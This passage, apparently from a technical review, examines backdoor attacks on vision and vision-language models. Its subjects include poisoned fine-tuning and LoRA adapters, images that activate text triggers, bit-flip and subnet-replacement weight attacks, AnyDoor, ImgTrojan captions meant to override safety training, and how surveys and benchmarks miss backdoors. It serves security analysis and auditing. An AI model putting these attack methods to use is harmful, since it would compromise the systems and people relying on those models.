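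The near-perfect figures apply to a chatbot that accepts questions from strangers. If a camera system always asks its model the same question, an attacker who can only change the scene can't insert the text trigger those figures depend on.

*BackdoorVLM* also compared fine-tuning different parts of the model, using the patch at a poisoning rate of 5%. Training the vision encoder alone gave a success rate of 99.8% for targeted refusal and 85.6% for perceptual hijack. Training the language model alone gave 99.6% and 45.7%. So fine-tuning can plant the backdoor in either part, even when the other is frozen.

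Training only a lightweight adapter does not prevent the attack either. In LoRA, a common way to save memory, the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Applying LoRA to the language model and the connecting network gave 99.5% for targeted refusal and 93.6% for perceptual hijack. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same parts gave only 59.5% for perceptual hijack. People share LoRA files separately from the base models, and these results suggest that such a file needs as much scrutiny as a whole model.

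The same experiment is a rough independent check on BadVision, which scored only 52.7% on perceptual hijack. The low score may mainly reflect how much BadVision depends on its specially optimised pattern, which the benchmark replaced with the common patch.

A developer would struggle to notice any of this from benchmark scores. LLaVA-1.5's captioning score rose from 106 before fine-tuning to about 126 after poisoned fine-tuning, probably because its captions became closer in style to the reference captions. Its question-answering score fell from 76.7 to about 75. These comparisons don't show how much of either change the poisoned examples caused, because the baseline is the model before fine-tuning rather than one fine-tuned on clean data.

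### Using an image to activate a text backdoor

In *Under the Skin* (October 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues complicate the division between text and image triggers. They start with a vision-language model that already has a backdoor with a text trigger, then find an image that activates the same backdoor.

The language model receives the question and the image as one sequence of vectors. A text trigger, such as the word "OpenAI", adds a particular vector to that sequence, and the backdoor responds to that vector largely regardless of whether it came from a word or from part of an image. So the attacker adjusts the image slightly until the vision encoder and the connecting network produce something close to the trigger's vector. The attack works without a trigger in the question or any tampering with the vision encoder.

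Wang and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma. They report that switching to an image improved the attack success rate by up to 330% on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. If that is a relative gain, the original rate was at most about 23%, so the figure reflects a low starting rate as much as a strong attack.

The attacker needs the model's parameters, the original trigger and knowledge of what it does. With the parameters alone, she could try to make an adversarial image that forces the output she wants. Wang and colleagues say that their method works better than this and takes less computation, because it only has to run the image through the encoder and the connecting network. A text backdoor therefore isn't necessarily harmless in a camera system with a fixed question. However, the attack makes precise changes to an image file, and these may be lost when a camera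 captures the image.

They argue that attackers have good reason to plant backdoors through text, since vision encoders are large and developers usually freeze them. This argument holds for an attacker who can only influence the fine-tuning, but it is less convincing for one who publishes encoders. BadVision altered LLaVA's vision encoder with only 5,000 images and about eight hours of computing.

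### Does later fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Clean data contains no triggered images, so fine-tuning a backdoored model on it does not directly penalize the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only if the changes made for the new task happen to disturb it. This should depend on which layers the developer updates, how much clean data she uses and how different her task is from the original one.

The experiments on image encoders cover only a few of the possible combinations:

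| Experiment | What changed after the attack | Clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A new classifier on top of a frozen encoder | 5,000 to about 73,000 images | 95.0–99.7% |
| Liu and Zhang, larger LLaVA | A bigger language model with the same encoder | None | 100% |
| Liu and Zhang, fine-tuned encoder | The encoder itself | 30,000 images, three passes | 93.8–94.7% |

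The first two rows show that a backdoor carries over to new uses, but not whether it can be removed, because the backdoored parameters never changed. In the first, an encoder trained on photographs of animals and vehicles passed its backdoor to a classifier for a quite different task, recognizing traffic signs. Adding more clean traffic signs to the classifier's training data would not have altered the encoder.

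Only the third row tests whether fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. Three passes over 30,000 images reduced the similarity between triggered images and the target image from 0.850 to 0.788, on a scale where 1 means identical features. The clean encoder's figure was 0.286, so fine-tuning removed only about a ninth of the similarity the attack had added.

This is one test of one encoder with one kind of trigger. Liu and Zhang don't give their learning rate, and fine-tuning with a very low rate would barely change the model. They also fine-tuned and tested on everyday photographs, which are similar to CLIP's original training data. The result is good evidence that light fine-tuning on similar images can leave a backdoor working, but it doesn't show what would happen after long fine-tuning on very different images, such as X-rays.

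Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Struppek and colleagues mention two methods from work on language models. One places the backdoor in the early layers, which helps it survive if the user mainly retrains the later ones. The other penalises changes that would conflict with the user's fine-tuning. The fact that fine-tuning removes an older backdoor is therefore only weak evidence that it will remove one designed to survive it.

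LoRA is a special case because it leaves the base model's original parameters unchanged. Any backdoor in them remains, and removing or swapping the adapter restores the original behaviour. The adapter might suppress the backdoor while it is in place, but only a test of the combined model could show that.

Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which the backdoor works only after the user compresses the model. A test done after fine-tuning therefore doesn't cover a version compressed later.

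## Threats at deployment

A developer who inspects her data, trains the model herself and tests it carefully can still end up with a backdoored model if someone changes it afterwards. In BadNets, the backdoor was already present during the acceptance test, which missed it. In a deployment-stage attack, the model may be clean when the user accepts it, so even a perfect test at that point would find nothing.

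An attacker at this stage has three quite different options:

- She can edit the file that stores the model's parameters. The change lasts until someone replaces the file.
- She can change bits in memory. A program that runs a model first copies the parameters from the file into memory, and the attacker alters only that copy. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that reloading the model from disk restores the clean parameters.
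- She can leave the parameters alone and give the model a specially made input.

### What a weight attack tries to achieve

The first two options are weight attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, write the attacker's aim as a search with a limit on how many parameters she may change. In the notation used earlier, and slightly simplified, she looks for

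$$\max_{w_\varepsilon}\; \operatorname{avg}\big[\log p_{w_\varepsilon}(y_0 \mid x_0) + \alpha \log p_{w_\varepsilon}(t \mid T(x_0))\big]$$

where $w_\varepsilon$ may differ from the honest parameters $w_0$ in at most $k$ places. Here $p_{w_\varepsilon}$ is the probability that the altered model gives to a label. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards the target label on triggered ones. The attacker uses $\alpha$ to set how much the second matters. A small $k$ makes the change harder to notice. It also makes the attack easier to carry out in memory, where each extra bit is one more thing that can go wrong.

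The two terms conflict. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that makes a model assign a chosen image to a target class by enlarging a single "bias", a constant that feeds into that class's score. Enlarging it enough would make the model assign ordinary images to that class too. A trigger helps because the altered parameters then need a large effect only when the trigger is present.

An attacker who doesn't use a trigger can put a few particular photographs in the second term instead.

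### How a small part of a network can carry a backdoor

Qi and colleagues propose subnet replacement, a backdoor attack that changes only a small part of the victim's network. The attacker replaces a slice of the network with a subnet, often just one channel wide, that she has trained to output roughly 0 for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, for images with the trigger. The subnet connects to the rest of the network only at the end, where its output feeds into the target class's score.

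Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "bird", and picks the label with the highest score. Without the trigger, the subnet adds about 0 to the "bird" score, so the answer is still "cat". With the trigger, it adds 20, so "bird" wins by 22 to 9, even though the rest of the network still scores "cat" higher.

The attacker has to know the network's design and be able to overwrite some of its parameters. She also needs a small number of unlabelled images similar to the model's usual inputs. She doesn't need to know the parameter values, so she can prepare one subnet in advance and use it on any model with the same design.

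Qi and colleagues attacked ten separately trained models of each design on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they attacked one public model of each design ten times, replacing a randomly chosen slice each time. These are the median results:

| Dataset and model | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.7% | 0.64 |
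| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 99.7% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.9% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 13.56 |

The attack success rate hardly depends on the network's design, but the accuracy loss does. VGG-16 is wide, and the subnet takes up less than 0.05% of its capacity. MobileNet-V2 is much more compact, so losing a slice lowers its accuracy more, and an owner who monitors accuracy would probably notice a drop of 9 or 14 points. The paper's introduction gives smaller losses for VGG-16 (0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and under one point on ImageNet), but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

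For these tests, Qi and colleagues changed the parameters with a script. In a separate laboratory test, they showed that an attacker who can run code on the victim's device could also swap in the subnet while the model is loading. The stored file then stays clean even though the running model has a backdoor.

### Why one changed bit can matter so much

Many deployed models are "quantized", which means that they store each parameter as a small whole number and multiply it by a fixed scale. In the usual 8-bit format, the leftmost bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Take a parameter stored as 5:

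| Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|
| 00000101 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 00000100 (last bit flipped) | 4 |
| 10000101 (first bit flipped) | −128 + 4 + 1 = −123 |

With a scale of 0.01, flipping the last bit changes the parameter from 0.05 to 0.04, while flipping the first changes it to −1.23.

Full-precision models store each parameter in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for an exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the digits. Flipping the exponent bit worth 2 multiplies or divides the number by four. Flipping the one worth 128 can turn 0.125 into about 4 × 10³⁷, and the model then stops working. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping one of the digit bits changes the parameter too little to plant a backdoor. An attacker who can flip only one bit therefore needs a change large enough to plant the backdoor but small enough to keep the model working.

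### Bit flips in theory and in real memory

*TBT* (2019) claimed to present the first attack that plants a backdoor by flipping bits after deployment. According to Roy and colleagues, the attack needed 84 flips in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and a 2021 attack called ProFlip needed 12.

Li, Meng and colleagues reduced the number of flipped bits to one. Their attack, OneFlip, works on full-precision models, including a vision transformer. It assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters, has a few ordinary images and can run a program on the machine that runs the model. The attack had an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on quantized models, with no average loss of accuracy.

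But an attacker can't flip just any bit, because the attacks rely on Rowhammer, the memory-access method mentioned earlier, and only some bits are vulnerable to it. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) said that earlier software simulations were often unrealistic for this reason, and presented what they described as the first such backdoor planted on hardware.

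Roy and colleagues add that the vulnerable bits differ from one memory module to the next, and that trying to flip one bit also flips others. They tested OneFlip on three modules from different manufacturers. It did well with ResNet-20 on the least vulnerable module, but the other five combinations went much worse:

| Model and module | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
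|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Micron | 83.2% | 90.2% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-20, Samsung | 66.7% | 90.2% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16, SK Hynix | 77.3% | 93.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16, Micron | 85.6% | 93.3% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16, Samsung | 70.1% | 93.3% | 66.7% |

Roy and colleagues compared OneFlip with their own attack, ROBBIN, using the same trigger size and position for both. OneFlip normally designs its trigger around the bit it flips, so these conditions may not have suited it. Unwanted flips are still a good explanation for the lost accuracy, since a trigger's design wouldn't affect accuracy on ordinary images.

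ROBBIN takes the unwanted flips into account when it plans the attack. Its success rate was about 90% or higher on all three real memory modules, but clean accuracy fell noticeably, to about 85% on ResNet-20. It also needed to change far more than one bit, with 70 to 86 changed in the quantized ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in the quantized VGG-16.

More than half of ROBBIN's measured success came from its trigger working as an adversarial example rather than from the changed bits. The trigger is a computer-optimised patch that covers about a tenth of the image. The patch misled an unaltered ResNet-20 model 49% of the time at full precision and 62% of the time when quantized. Changing the bits raised these figures to 90% and 95%.

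### AnyDoor and the dispute over its name

AnyDoor, introduced in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't change the model. The attacker computes one pattern, such as a noisy border, that she can add to any image. With the pattern present, the model should answer ordinary questions as usual but give the attacker's chosen answer if the question contains a trigger word, such as "SUDO".

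Lu and colleagues imagine someone sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera, so that it appears in every image the camera takes. A person could then say the trigger word days later. The researchers call this demonstration "primarily conceptual", and their measurements come from edited image files.

With a frame six pixels wide as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 output the attacker's exact sentence for 89.5% to 95.5% of triggered questions, depending on the dataset. The rate fell to 46.5% when the target output was a command to delete an account. Cropping and resizing the images made little difference. Random noise reduced the success rate from 95.5% to 45.5% on computer-generated images, but only from 89.5% to 74.0% on one set of ordinary photographs.

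The pattern also affected answers to questions without the trigger word. Lu and colleagues compared these with the model's answers to the unaltered images using BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which identical answers score 100. With the six-pixel frame, the scores were 41 to 47. Answers worded differently can still be correct, but these scores don't show that the model behaves as it did before.

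Lu and colleagues call AnyDoor a backdoor because the attacker sets it up at one time and activates it at another. In an ordinary adversarial attack, both happen at once, through the altered image. With AnyDoor, one person could attach the sticker and another could say the word later. In the meantime, the robot would seem normal to anyone using it, much as a backdoored model seems normal to its owner.

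There are three reasons to call the attack by Lu and colleagues an adversarial example. It never changes the model's parameters, which is the test that Wu and colleagues use. Lu and colleagues also compute the pattern with the same techniques used for adversarial examples that work across many images. Finally, the word "SUDO" has no effect if someone removes the sticker.

The second argument is stronger if a backdoor means a hidden behaviour in a model. The robot as a whole, with the sticker on its lens, behaves as though it had a backdoor, but its model doesn't contain one. Replacing the model with a fresh copy therefore wouldn't help. Knowing to check the camera matters more than what the attack is called.

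### Who could plausibly carry out these attacks?

SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* quotes the paper on the attack as concluding that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models secret and the attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model. Qiang Zeng, who led the team, told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources who has access to both the model and the machine. The risk therefore depends on how often attackers can get both.

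The attack's requirements are easiest to meet on a shared server. Many companies run publicly released models, so the attacker may already have the parameters, and cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one machine. She can also upload an edited image, which delivers the trigger exactly. But ROBBIN requires her program to run on the same machine as the victim's, and she must already have tested that machine's memory. Roy and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop computer with an ordinary processor, so their results don't show that it works in a commercial cloud or on a model running in a graphics card's memory.

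On a phone, an attacker can often study the model by installing the same app on her own device. Changing the victim's copy is harder, because phones normally prevent one app from altering another's files. She would need to exploit a security flaw or persuade the victim to install a tampered app. Zeng suggests, as an untested possibility, that a browser on a phone could run both the attacker's code and the AI system.

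A car doesn't normally run strangers' programs, so a bit-flip attacker would first have to break into its computer. A tampered software update seems the more serious threat, since it could put the same altered file into many cars, and the file would survive a restart. The trigger would also have to work through the car's camera. Qi and colleagues trained some of their subnets on triggers of varied size, angle and brightness, and show photographs in which physical triggers worked, but they give no success rate for physical triggers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This could deliver an exact digital trigger, but the attacker would also need access to the car's electronics.

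AnyDoor requires the model's parameters, control over the images and someone to supply the trigger word, but no access to the computer. The attack suits a robot that takes spoken instructions from strangers. It makes less sense for a chatbot where the same person uploads the picture and asks the question, because that person gains little from separating the two steps.

### What a check of the training data misses

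Checking the training data can't reveal any of these attacks. Subnet replacement and bit flips alter a model after training, and AnyDoor alters only the inputs given to the trained model. Abbasi and colleagues say that parameter changes in general bypass defences based on cleaning the dataset.

Inspecting the training images would not show that a model is safe from the attack by Dong and colleagues in *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need*. Its attacker also takes part in training, but the danger comes from how she trains the model.

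Clean data is still useful after an attack because the owner can retrain from it if she has lost her trusted copy of the model. If she has the copy, she can restore it to replace an edited file or reload it to undo flipped bits. But an attacker who still has access to the machine can then make the same change again.

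## Where backdoors stand in surveys of trustworthy large vision models

A model may be untrustworthy even if its developer has found no backdoor at any of the four stages. It might describe objects that aren't in the picture, copy a photograph from its training data or draw every flight attendant as a woman. Surveys of trustworthy large vision models discuss backdoors alongside these problems, so they can help the developer decide how much effort to spend on backdoors.

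### Four concerns and ten topics

Guo and colleagues wrote their survey in 2023, when most reviews of trustworthy large models dealt with language. They group ten topics under four concerns:

| Concern | Topics | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | Deepfakes; sexual or violent images | A user who wants the harmful output |
| Vulnerability | Data poisoning; backdoors; adversarial examples | An outside attacker |
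| Inherent issues | Copyright; privacy; bias; hallucination (describing things that aren't there) | The model itself, without malice from the user |
| Interpretability | Explaining how a model reaches its answers | People can't see why the model answered as it did |

They define vulnerability as a model's inability to withstand malicious attacks from outside, and backdoors fit that definition. They distinguish backdoors from the other two attacks by the symptom, which is a specific output when the model receives a specific signal.

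"Vulnerability" is a reasonable heading for backdoors that an outsider creates by slipping altered pictures into a training set. It fits less well when the model's own publisher planted the backdoor, as in one version of BadEncoder, because the model then does what its publisher trained it to do. A buyer who thinks of a vulnerability as something a careful supplier would fix might not think to check the supplier itself.

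Guo and colleagues don't rank the four concerns, but they give different kinds of evidence for each. People used Stable Diffusion to make fake nude pictures of celebrities, which users discussed on the forum 4chan. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2 occasionally reproduced its training images. The survey's backdoor examples are all attacks that researchers carried out to test whether they would work.

The survey states that training data "often contains toxic data or carefully designed backdoors", which is too strong a claim for backdoors. One study it cites for this, by Carlini and colleagues, searched two datasets for maliciously altered images and found none.

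For most uses, a hallucination is a much more likely failure than a backdoor. Backdoors deserve more attention when someone would gain from a particular wrong answer and could show the model the trigger. That is more plausible for a camera that controls entry to a building than for an app that captions holiday photographs. Even then, an attacker may prefer adversarial examples, which Guo and colleagues consider the easiest of the three attacks because most people have no access to a model's training data.

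Their table of results can also mislead, because it omits accuracy on clean pictures. For BadEncoder, it lists a 100% success rate on CLIP when CLIP sorts house numbers by class name. That classifier is one of the two that were too inaccurate on clean pictures for anyone to deploy, so a reader who relied on the table would mistake one of BadEncoder's least realistic results for one of its best.

### Does greater capacity make backdoors more serious?

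Guo and colleagues argue that backdoors become a more severe threat as models get better at memorising. They suggest that a large model has ample capacity to learn the link between a trigger and the attacker's output, even from a little poisoned data. Their only source for this is another survey, *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and they cite no experiment.

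Even a small model has enough parameters for a simple trigger, though. A linear classifier for MNIST digits, for example, computes a score for each digit by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The corner pixel is always dark in ordinary pictures, so its brightness is 0 and its weight has no effect. An attacker can therefore set that weight to 20 in the score for "4" without changing any ordinary answer. When the pixel is fully bright, with a value of 1, it adds 20 to that score, and the classifier will probably answer "4". This backdoor uses only one parameter, which is why the linear support vector machine mentioned at the start could learn a backdoor almost perfectly.

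Capacity matters more when the backdoor competes with the model's normal task. With subnet replacement, a wide network's extra capacity made the backdoor harder to notice but hardly changed how often it worked. Liu and Zhang also suggested a lack of capacity as a possible reason BadEncoder failed on LLaVA.

Neither case shows whether a larger model learns a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. To test that directly, researchers would have to train several sizes of the same vision model on the same images and find the smallest number of poisoned examples that implants a backdoor in each. Comparing two existing encoders, as Huang and colleagues did, isn't enough, because such encoders usually differ in design as well as size.

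Recent experiments on language models come closer to testing whether larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size, so large models were about as easy to poison as small ones. In *ToxScreen*, success rates did not rise steadily with size, which suggests that capacity is not the main influence.

These results support a narrower claim than the survey's. Spare capacity can reduce the accuracy a model loses when an attacker plants a backdoor, and a large model isn't safe just because its training data is vast. The results don't show that a backdoor becomes easier to plant each time a model grows.

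A better reason to worry about large models is that many people build on them. Guo and colleagues also warn of "catastrophic damage" to the applications that depend on a backdoored model. One altered encoder can pass its backdoor to many classifiers. This danger depends on how widely developers reuse the encoder, not on its size.

### How later surveys place backdoors

Later surveys divide the same problems differently. *Safety at Scale* (2025) reviews 574 technical papers on six kinds of large model, including agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that take in images and text.

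Two surveys from 2026 cover multimodal models, which combine text with images, sound or video. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, discusses threats and safeguards. (They are not the Li and colleagues who wrote *Backdoor Learning*.) *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Jain, Arık and Thakur, concentrates on attacks.

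Two more surveys cover foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers nine dimensions, from bias to the detection of AI-generated content. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) covers only security.

| Survey | Scope and models | Life-cycle stages | Place of backdoors |
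|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Trustworthiness of image-text encoders, image generators and vision-language models | Data collection, training and inference, when discussing defences | Under vulnerability; all the triggers are digital |
| *Safety at Scale* | Safety of vision, language, image-text and image-generation models, and agents | Names data poisoning, training manipulation and parameter editing as ways in | One of ten attack types, sometimes merged with poisoning |
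| Ye and colleagues | Safety of vision-language models | Training and inference | Under training; physical triggers included |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Safety of multimodal models, mostly vision-language | Sorts attacks by how the model combines its inputs instead | Spread over three categories |
| Jain and colleagues | Attacks on multimodal language models | Separates training-time attacks from the rest | With training-time poisoning |
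| Yang and colleagues | Reliability and responsibility of language, multimodal, image-generation and video-generation models | Training, then adaptation to a task | Security is the closest of the nine dimensions |
| Wang and Luan | Security across vision, language, audio and graphs | Sorts threats by direction, such as data to model | Poisoning runs from data to model |

Ye and colleagues divide attacks into two phases, but an attack that flips bits in a running model fits neither. They define inference-phase attacks as ones that don't change the model's parameters, and say that training-phase attacks typically need access to the training data. Flipping bits changes the parameters without touching the training data. Their survey is still more useful than Guo and colleagues' for someone with a camera system, because it covers triggers placed in the scene around a car and the other doesn't.

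*Safety at Scale* lists parameter editing as a way to plant a backdoor. But its summary table puts the TrojViT attack under "data poisoning", while its text describes a method that reduces the number of bits the attacker has to flip in the stored parameters. A developer who relied on the table would check her images instead of the parameters. The survey omits experimental details to keep its descriptions short, so readers need the original papers for success rates.

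The survey's section on vision models is still a good guide to what researchers have attacked. It describes five backdoor attacks on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. It reviews only one, BadSAM, on the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in a picture. In BadSAM, the attacker adds layers to adapt the model to a new task and puts the backdoor in those layers. The survey calls this area underexplored, so the small number of published attacks is not good evidence that such models are safe.

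Li, Zhao and colleagues group backdoors by the step of a multimodal model they affect, so that a developer knows which part to examine. The model first turns each input into vectors, then brings the image and text vectors into a common form, and finally combines them. BadVision corrupts the image encoder, so it belongs with attacks on a single kind of input. TrojVLM trains the component that joins the encoder to the language model, so it comes under misalignment between images and text. Attacks that need a trigger in both the image and the text belong to the last step.

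They also describe a backdoor, BadSem, whose trigger is a mismatch between picture and text, such as text that gives the wrong colour for an object in the picture. The picture and the text can both look ordinary, so someone who screened the images and questions separately would have no reason to reject either.

Surveys place the same attack, ImgTrojan, under quite different headings. The attacker takes an ordinary picture in the training data and replaces its caption with text meant to override the model's safety training. Ye and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 50% of the time with just one such pair. They classify it as label poisoning, which they list separately from backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues list it among threats to the last step, where the model combines its inputs. Jain and colleagues put it under both safety and poisoning, and it is the only one of the 65 works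 in their main comparison to appear in two families. If the unsafe answers appear only when the user shows the model that picture, the picture is a trigger and ImgTrojan is a backdoor.

The number of papers under each heading is a poor measure of risk. Jain and colleagues count 11 of their 65 works as attacks on training, fewer than in any of their other three families, while *Safety at Scale* names backdoors among the three most studied attacks. Both results depend on which papers the surveys include. For example, Jain and colleagues leave out work that hasn't been peer-reviewed. Both also reflect what researchers have chosen to study, which may bear little relation to what attackers do.

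Yang and colleagues limit their survey to models used as their developers intended, and leave deliberate misuse to others. Backdoors are hard to classify under that limit. If an attacker marks a stop sign to trigger a backdoor in a car's vision model, the attacker is misusing the model, but the driver is still using the car properly.

### When a backdoor looks like another problem

Hallucination, bias and unsafe content are types of model failure, and a backdoor can cause any of them. A test for these failures may therefore miss the backdoor, or testers may see its effects and attribute them to another cause.

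Guo and colleagues describe two common tests for hallucination. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those in the picture, and POPE consists of questions to the model about whether particular objects are there. Testers normally run both on ordinary pictures, which LLaVA with the BadVision encoder still captions well. A hallucination test without the trigger would therefore probably show only slightly worse results than usual.

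A user who came across one of the false descriptions would naturally take it for a hallucination, because clean models also describe things that aren't there. Li, Zhao and colleagues treat hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, without an active attacker. That is fair for ordinary hallucinations, but a user can't tell from the wrong caption alone whether a backdoor caused it. The mistake would matter because the remedies differ. For example, they report that higher-resolution images reduce hallucinations, but such images wouldn't remove a backdoor from the encoder.

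**Unsafe content.** The poisoned Qwen2.5-VL in *BackdoorVLM* followed more than twice as many harmful instructions with the trigger patch as without it. A standard safety test would not include the patch, so it would record only the lower rate.

Ye and colleagues ran two such tests on Janus-Pro-7B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, SIUO, each picture and each question is harmless alone, but together they can lead to an unsafe answer. Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 84.4% of SIUO's open-ended questions, compared with 78.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model's design or a lack of safety training. Neither test was designed to detect a trigger, so the results are not evidence for or against a backdoor.

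The 84.4%, which they call an "attack success rate", is the share of all test questions that got an unsafe answer. There is no trigger or target label, so the number can't be compared with the success rates of BadVision or BadEncoder.

Struppek and colleagues altered a text encoder so that a Cyrillic letter in the description can change one attribute of the generated picture. An attacker could choose an attribute that demeans a group of people, and an audit that used only ordinary descriptions would miss it. But Guo and colleagues also cite work in which replacing a word with a synonym brought out cultural stereotypes in DALL·E 2 without any tampering. So if a tiny change of wording changes the people in a picture, an auditor could be looking at either a backdoor or a bias in the training data.

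An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can use a trusted copy of the same model to help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. In a hypothetical example, the suspect model wrongly describes 3% of ordinary pictures and 90% of pictures with a certain sticker, while the trusted copy gets 3% and 8% wrong. The sticker raises the trusted copy's error rate by 5 percentage points, probably because it hides part of the scene, but it raises the suspect model's by 87. A backdoor is a likely explanation for the other 82 points. If both models had failed on 90% of the pictures with the sticker, the auditor would have found a weakness that they share.

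### Can a single score represent a backdoor?

Buyers often want one number for how far they can trust a model, and benchmarks seem to provide a way to get one. Ye and colleagues describe MultiTrust, which tests 21 models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Someone could average the results for these five areas.

An average hides a backdoor almost completely, even when the test happens to include the trigger. Let $q$ be the share of test inputs with the trigger, $A_0$ the accuracy on ordinary inputs and $A_1$ the accuracy on triggered ones. The overall accuracy is

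$$A = (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,A_1$$

Suppose $A_0$ is 94% and $A_1$ is 2%. A test without triggers gives 94%. If one input in a thousand has the trigger, the result is

$$0.999 \times 94\% + 0.001 \times 2\% \approx 93.9\%$$

No buyer would notice the difference. The figure would also poorly predict what happens in use, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. The trigger could stay out of a camera's view for a year and then appear on the day that matters to the attacker.

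A backdoor could even improve a model's score on some safety tests. On several of them, a higher refusal rate counts as better because the questions are harmful. One of the backdoors in *BackdoorVLM* makes a model refuse to answer whenever the trigger is present, so the model's score would rise if the trigger appeared in such a test. The same backdoor would lower the model's score on MOSSBench, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions. Combining the two results could hide that drop, which would be the only sign of the problem.

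Adding backdoors as a sixth heading is an obvious improvement, but averaging the scores can still rank a backdoored model above one with no backdoor. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of the five existing headings and 0 on backdoors, because a known trigger works every time. Its average of 66.7 would place it above a model with no backdoor that scores 65 on all six headings.

Setting a pass mark for each heading avoids this. It also fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that nobody deploying a large model can ignore any of the problems they list, though they add that solving all of them at once in one model is still largely unexplored. However, a pass on backdoors would cover only the triggers the testers tried, so a model with a different trigger could get full marks.

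*Safety at Scale* describes SWARM, an attack on vision transformers that uses a "switch token", an extra piece of input that turns the malicious behaviour on or off. With the switch off, the model could appear normal even to a tester who had the right trigger.

A backdoor result should be reported with the triggers tested, the model version, the attack success rate and the rate for a clean model on the same images. An entry might read "yellow squares of three sizes on 500 stop signs, 1% read as speed limits, 1% for the clean model, no other trigger tested". A buyer worried about stickers on road signs can use that entry, and a buyer worried about a trigger in the driver's spoken instructions can see that no such trigger was tested.

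## Why a trigger that works on image files can fail in front of a camera

Most of the success rates given so far come from image files that researchers edited after the camera recorded them. An attacker who can't edit the files has to use a physical trigger, a real object, mark or light in the scene. The camera then has to record the trigger clearly enough for the model to respond to it.

Wu and colleagues describe physical triggers as "rarely studied" and mention only a few attempts, in areas such as face recognition and driving. They call an attack physical if the trigger is a real object when the model is in use. The training images can still be digitally edited, so the attacker may never need to photograph the object.

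Abbasi and colleagues say that real objects often work well as triggers, but that success depends on the object's position, the camera angle and the image quality. The evidence is good for position but less clear for angle and image quality, because the main study they cite used photographs taken mostly from the front, and its larger triggers kept working under blur and compression. Their second citation has the same label as a paper on weight poisoning that they cite elsewhere, so it may be a mistake.

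The experiments below date from 2020 to 2024 and tested image classifiers, mostly ones that recognise faces. They don't show how a current vision-language model would respond to the same objects.

### From a design to a camera image

Suppose an attacker designs a black square, prints it as a sticker 6 cm wide and wears it on her forehead. Printing already changes the trigger, because printers don't reproduce colours exactly. That hardly matters for a black square, but it would probably ruin a faint pattern like BadVision's.

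Some digital triggers can't easily be turned into physical objects. The input-aware attack computes its trigger from the finished image, which doesn't exist until the camera has recorded it. WaNet slightly warps the whole picture, which a sticker can't do.

An attacker can avoid printing a trigger by using an object from a shop, such as sunglasses. But if she loses them, the model may process the replacement pair differently.

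Distance and angle then determine how much of the trigger reaches the camera. For a flat sticker of width $W$ at distance $d$, turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, the width in the photograph is roughly

$$\text{width in pixels} \approx \frac{F\, W \cos\theta}{d}$$

where $F$ is the focal length of the camera, measured in pixels. Take an invented camera with $F = 3{,}000$ that makes photographs 4,000 pixels wide. Many classifiers shrink their input to 224 pixels, so the last column matters most:

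| Position of the 6 cm sticker | Width in the photograph | Width after shrinking to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away, facing the camera | 180 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 5 m away, facing the camera | 36 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 5 m away, turned by 60° | 18 pixels | 1 pixel |

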